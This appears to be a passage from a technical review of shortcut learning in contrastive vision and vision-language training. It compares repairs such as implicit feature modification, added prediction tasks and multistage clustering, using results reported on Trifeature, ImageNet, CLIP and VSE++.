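In the earlier batch of four, an encoder that encoded only the clock gave the partner a cosine of 1 and each negative a cosine of 0, which become scores of 5 and 0 at a temperature of 0.2. With ε = 0.1, the scores become 4.5 and 0.5, and the partner's probability p falls from 0.980 to 0.948. The factor 1 − p, which scales the gradient, rises from 0.020 to 0.052. In general, each negative's weight relative to the partner is multiplied by exp(2ε/τ), which is 2.7 here.

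In the formula, the adversary changes all the negatives' scores by the same amount, whichever feature produced them, so the stronger gradient does not point towards any particular missing feature. If an encoder gives both views of every image the same vector, the modified loss, like the ordinary one, depends only on how the vectors are distributed over the sphere. The encoders from the circle example that represent only the clock or only the player would therefore still have equal loss. With unlimited negatives, the modification adds only the constant 2ε/τ to the loss, which leaves the gradient unchanged. Any benefit must therefore come from how training proceeds with a limited number of negatives. This fits gradient starvation better than the account based on minima.

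In Robinson and colleagues' tests on Trifeature, averaged over three runs, implicit feature modification improved the probes' accuracy on colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures. The gains on ordinary images were small. With MoCo-v2, a version of momentum contrast, accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes rose from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on ε. On medical images from a study of chronic lung disease, the representation explained more of the variance in one measure of lung function (0.615, up from 0.566), but most classification results changed by less than two percentage points.

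Robinson and colleagues also checked what kind of feature had improved. They made tiny changes to images until a probe predicted a randomly chosen class, then retrained the probe on the changed images with that class as the label, so that only fragile pixel patterns connected each image to its new label. On normal test images, the retrained probes averaged 55.5% accuracy with the new method and 56.7% with SimCLR, so the improvement did not come from encoding these patterns better.

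### Predicting the input as well as matching it

Li and colleagues kept the contrastive loss and added a task that an encoder cannot do well if it ignores part of the image. They hide several patches of an image, and a decoder has to restore the whole image from the encoder's output. The total loss is

L = L_c + 10 L_p

where L_c is the contrastive loss and L_p is the pixel error of the restored image. They found it better to train on L_p alone first and then on both. The decoder adds to the cost of training, but not to the cost of using the encoder afterwards.

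Their clearest test used images that each showed a handwritten digit on a randomly chosen photograph. The table gives the accuracy of probes on the frozen encoders.

| Training | Digit | Photographed object |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 14.9% | 47.3% |
| MoCo | 15.7% | 48.5% |
| BYOL | 15.5% | 49.0% |
| Contrast and prediction | 88.3% | 46.5% |
| Labels for both | 93.0% | 54.5% |

The added task restored digit accuracy without harder negatives or a higher ceiling on the mutual information bound, though object accuracy fell by one to three percentage points. BYOL, which has no negatives, had learned the digit as poorly as SimCLR. Raising SimCLR's output from 512 to 1,024 dimensions left digit accuracy at about 16%, so a lack of output dimensions does not explain the failure either.

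The result therefore favours the explanation that the ordinary loss has minima that omit features, because an encoder that does not represent the digit can match the two views but cannot restore the digit's pixels. The result is also consistent with gradient starvation, since the pixel error keeps supplying a gradient after the matching task becomes easy. Li and colleagues' main results do not include a model trained only to fill in patches of these images, so it is unclear whether the contrastive loss contributed anything to the digit score.

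On ImageNet, the prediction task of filling in patches gave 43.7% accuracy on its own. With all the usual augmentations, the combined method was no better than MoCo, at 71.0% compared with 71.1%. With random cropping as the only augmentation, MoCo fell to 59.0% and the combined method to 64.1%. The prediction task so recovered part of the accuracy lost by removing colour distortion and the other augmentations, without anyone having to identify colour as the shortcut.

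On photographs of faces, accuracy was higher than with the best of the other methods for age group (50.0% versus 44.5%) and gender (87.2% versus 78.6%), but lower for ethnicity (61.2% versus 62.3%). Most of these differences shrank to about one point when Li and colleagues trained the whole encoder further on labels. On the digit images, this further training raised even SimCLR's digit accuracy to 92.4%, so with enough labels an encoder can still learn a feature that contrastive training suppressed.

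### Starting again with negatives from the same cluster

Zhang and colleagues' multistage contrastive learning trains several encoders in turn. After the first encoder is trained in the ordinary way, the k-means algorithm groups images with similar vectors into clusters. A new encoder then starts from random weights, and each anchor's negatives come only from its own cluster. If the first encoder relied on colour, the anchor and its negatives have similar colours, so the new encoder has to use other features to tell them apart. In later stages, negatives come only from images that shared the anchor's cluster at every earlier stage. The final representation joins the vectors from all the encoders, which keeps the features learned earlier.

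The researchers tested this on images that combine a CIFAR-10 photograph with an MNIST digit in a fourth channel. In their first table, a probe identifies the photographed object with 0.10 accuracy from SimCLR's representation, which is chance level for ten classes, and 0.77 from MoCo-v2's. Both methods score at least 0.98 on the digit.

These figures do not show that MoCo-v2 is generally immune to the shortcut. SimCLR's results in this table match the ones Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere at a temperature of 0.5, and at 0.1 SimCLR reached 0.29. Temperature is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because none of the three settings they tried brought SimCLR near 0.77. MoCo-v2's stored vectors may help, since a larger set of negatives contains more digits that look almost like the anchor's. The loose-bounds and gradient-starvation explanations would both predict this. But MoCo-v2 also encodes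 its negatives with a slowly updated copy of the network, and the table does not separate the effects of these two differences. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, even a very large store of negatives did not protect an encoder from planted bits.

Zhang and colleagues then compared several ways to prevent shortcuts, all based on SimCLR. Feature dropout alters the input image to disrupt the cue the model is using, and a temperature schedule varies the temperature during training. For every method except the schedule, they chose the best of three temperatures. The average in the last column also includes three facial attributes.

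| Method | Shape | Texture | Colour | Photographed object | Digit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 81% | 99% | 100% | 29% | 98% | 83% |
| Implicit feature modification | 99% | 99% | 100% | 11% | 99% | 82% |
| Feature dropout | 75% | 73% | 78% | 78% | 86% | 82% |
| Temperature schedule | 93% | 100% | 100% | 9% | 99% | 77% |
| Multistage learning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 99% | 93% |

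Implicit feature modification almost solved the problem with shape but did not help with the photographed object. This may be because the easy feature takes far more values in the combined images than in Trifeature. Trifeature has ten colours, so about one negative in ten shares the anchor's colour, which pushes the model to learn shape. In the combined images, nearly every photograph comes with a different handwritten digit, so hardly any negative has a digit that resembles the anchor's, and giving all negatives more weight does not create any that do. Feature dropout recovered the object but made the features that SimCLR already represented well harder to decode.

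Multistage learning creates the missing hard negatives by grouping similar digits in one cluster. When Zhang and colleagues used two clusters per stage, the encoders ignored the photograph through stage 4 and switched to it abruptly at stage 5. By then the earlier stages had divided the images into as many as 32 groups. With five clusters per stage, the third encoder already had up to 25 groups, and the encoders recovered the object much sooner. The encoder seems to switch once the digits within a group are hard enough to tell apart.

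Multistage learning had an advantage in training time and size in this comparison, because it used three encoders with 200 passes through the data each, whereas implicit feature modification and feature dropout each used one encoder with 200 passes. Longer training alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the temperature schedule had 600 passes and still scored 9% on the object.

Another test bears on the order of learning. Zhang and colleagues started each encoder from the previous one's weights instead of from random weights. On Trifeature at a temperature of 0.5, accuracy on shape was 40% after the second stage and 42% after the third, compared with 72% and 75% when each encoder started from random weights, although the loss and the way of choosing negatives were the same. Harder negatives were therefore not enough to make an encoder learn shape well once it had learned the easy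 features. Neither the ln N ceiling nor a set of equally good minima would explain why the starting weights matter so much.

The gains were smaller on natural images. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 45.6% to 48.2% over three stages, but the resulting encoder took three times as much computation to run. Joining three ordinary encoders might also have raised accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues did not report that comparison. They then trained OpenAI's CLIP for three more stages and tested it on pairs of images that CLIP tends to confuse, such as a rabbit facing left and one facing right. Average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6%, but accuracy on orientation and direction fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. The scores move in steps of about 6.7 points, which suggests only 15 test items per attribute. The extra training took about 3% of the computation originally spent on CLIP, and the combined encoder takes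 75% more computation to run. Averaging the weights of the four encoders avoided the extra computation at run time and gave an average accuracy of 29.6%.

Small datasets also limit how many groups the method can use, because each group has to contain enough images for a batch. With 50,000 images and batches of 256, it can use at most 195 groups.

### Codes planted in images and captions

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues tested two ways to reduce a shortcut that identifies each image in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024). They placed a number in handwritten digits over the top of each image and added the same number to the end of its captions. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP and trained a smaller contrastive model, VSE++, from scratch.

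The datasets, Flickr30k and MS-COCO, have five captions per image. The score is the recall sum, which adds six percentages and has a maximum of 600. Three are the percentages of images for which a correct caption is among the model's top one, five or ten choices. The other three are the percentages of captions for which the correct image is among the top one, five or ten.

When Bleeker and colleagues trained CLIP and VSE++ with a unique number added to each image and its caption, both models matched test images and captions perfectly as long as the numbers were present. Without the numbers, VSE++ did about as well as guessing, and CLIP did worse than before it was fine-tuned. Adding the numbers to only the images or only the captions, where they could not help with matching, did not lower CLIP's scores and lowered those of VSE++ slightly at most. This suggests that the numbers did not simply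 cover up the image or confuse the text.

They also drew the numbers at random from sets of different sizes. With larger sets, fewer negatives shared the anchor's number, and the models did worse without the numbers. Giving every image the same number did not harm CLIP. These results agree with the experiments on planted bits in still images. CLIP's results also show that a shortcut can displace features an encoder has already learned, as happened with the ball in Pong, and gradient starvation alone does not explain this loss.

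One repair, latent target decoding, is similar in purpose to the method of Li and colleagues. It aims to keep the caption encoder from discarding the caption's content by training a decoder to turn the model's vector for a caption into the vector that Sentence-BERT, a separate pretrained language model, gives the same caption. The other repair is implicit feature modification. The table gives recall sums averaged over three runs, tested without the numbers. In the last two columns, the value before the arrow is for ordinary contrastive training on images with unique numbers. The researchers ran this baseline separately for each comparison.

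| Model and data | Trained without numbers | Latent target decoding | Implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 → 463.6 | 436.7 → 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 → 223.4 | 159.4 → 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 → 274.6 | 2.9 → 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 → 71.3 | 0.6 → 0.7 |

Latent target decoding helped in all four cases but recovered only 19% to 67% of the performance lost to the numbers. Its decoder acts on the caption encoder, so the image encoder gets no comparable training to retain information about the scene. Implicit feature modification recovered 55% of the performance CLIP lost on Flickr30k and 26% on MS-COCO, but had no effect on VSE++.

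The failure with VSE++ resembles the failure with the combined photographs and digits. In both cases the shortcut separated nearly all the negatives, and the encoder started from random weights. CLIP started with features that could already match images to captions, so the modified loss only had to preserve them. This may explain the difference, but so may CLIP's much larger size and different architecture.

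Bleeker and colleagues also prove that when two captions mention different details, an image representation with only the information needed for one caption cannot contain everything needed for both. For example, one caption may say that a car is red and another that it is on a street. The proof assumes that contrastive training discards all other information, although they acknowledge that no explicit term in the loss requires this. Each image also has to match all five of its captions over a full pass through the data, which favors an encoder that keeps both details. Furthermore, the theorem concerns information that differs between captions, whereas the experiment also removed information that the captions shared.

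### Whether a repair needs to know the shortcut

Some repairs, such as colour distortion, work only if someone has identified the shortcut. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) describes another, a training term that targets the traces cameras leave in images, which vision encoders pick up. Other repairs depend on knowing which feature is missing. Tonmoy replaced varied sound captions with 16 short labels that named emotion, because the model had failed to learn emotion.

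The repairs in the next table don't require either to be named, but each makes an assumption about the shortcut or the missing feature.

| Repair | Explanation that its results favour | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | None in particular | A small change to the image can remove the shortcut |
| Implicit feature modification | Gradient starvation | Some negatives share the shortcut, or the encoder already has other features |
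| Added prediction task | Minima that omit features | The missing feature affects what the model has to predict |
| Negatives from the same cluster | Gradient starvation and the order of learning | The clusters follow the shortcut |

The repairs in earlier sections rely on similar assumptions. Patch-level contrast works best if the shortcut occupies a small area, a Lipschitz constraint if it changes few pixels, and negatives from the same trajectory if it stays constant over time. Spectral decoupling assumes that relying on the shortcut produces overconfident outputs, whatever form the shortcut takes.

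None of the repairs in the table raises the ln N ceiling, so a low ceiling is not enough on its own to hide a feature. Loose bounds may still contribute, because the loss can fall only over a limited range. If all the negatives share the shortcut, learning it no longer uses up part of that range, which leaves more of it for other features at the same batch size.

*Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) argues that suppression is caused by the part of the contrastive loss that spreads vectors over the sphere. It suggests changing that part to use unbalanced optimal transport, which matches two distributions less strictly. Chen and colleagues had already replaced the same part with another transport distance, but this did not stop planted bits from suppressing other features. Wu and colleagues replaced the whole contrastive loss. Their loss takes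 less computation than SimCLR's if the batch is much larger than the number of output dimensions, but can take more if it is much smaller.

Recent studies that compare several fixes mostly test networks trained on labels. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) finds that regularization helps but does not adequately separate shortcuts from the features that determine the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares rebalancing the training data, adversarial training, and methods that split the representation into separate parts. It also tests rebalancing combined with each of the others.

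A repair that does not mention the shortcut may still depend on knowledge of it through the choice of settings. Zhang and colleagues chose the temperature for most methods based on its results, and Bleeker and colleagues chose the strength of both repairs using retrieval scores on validation data. Someone who does not know which features later tasks will need has no such score. The ordinary training loss is a poor substitute, since on Trifeature the encoders with the lowest loss tended to be the worst at shape and texture.
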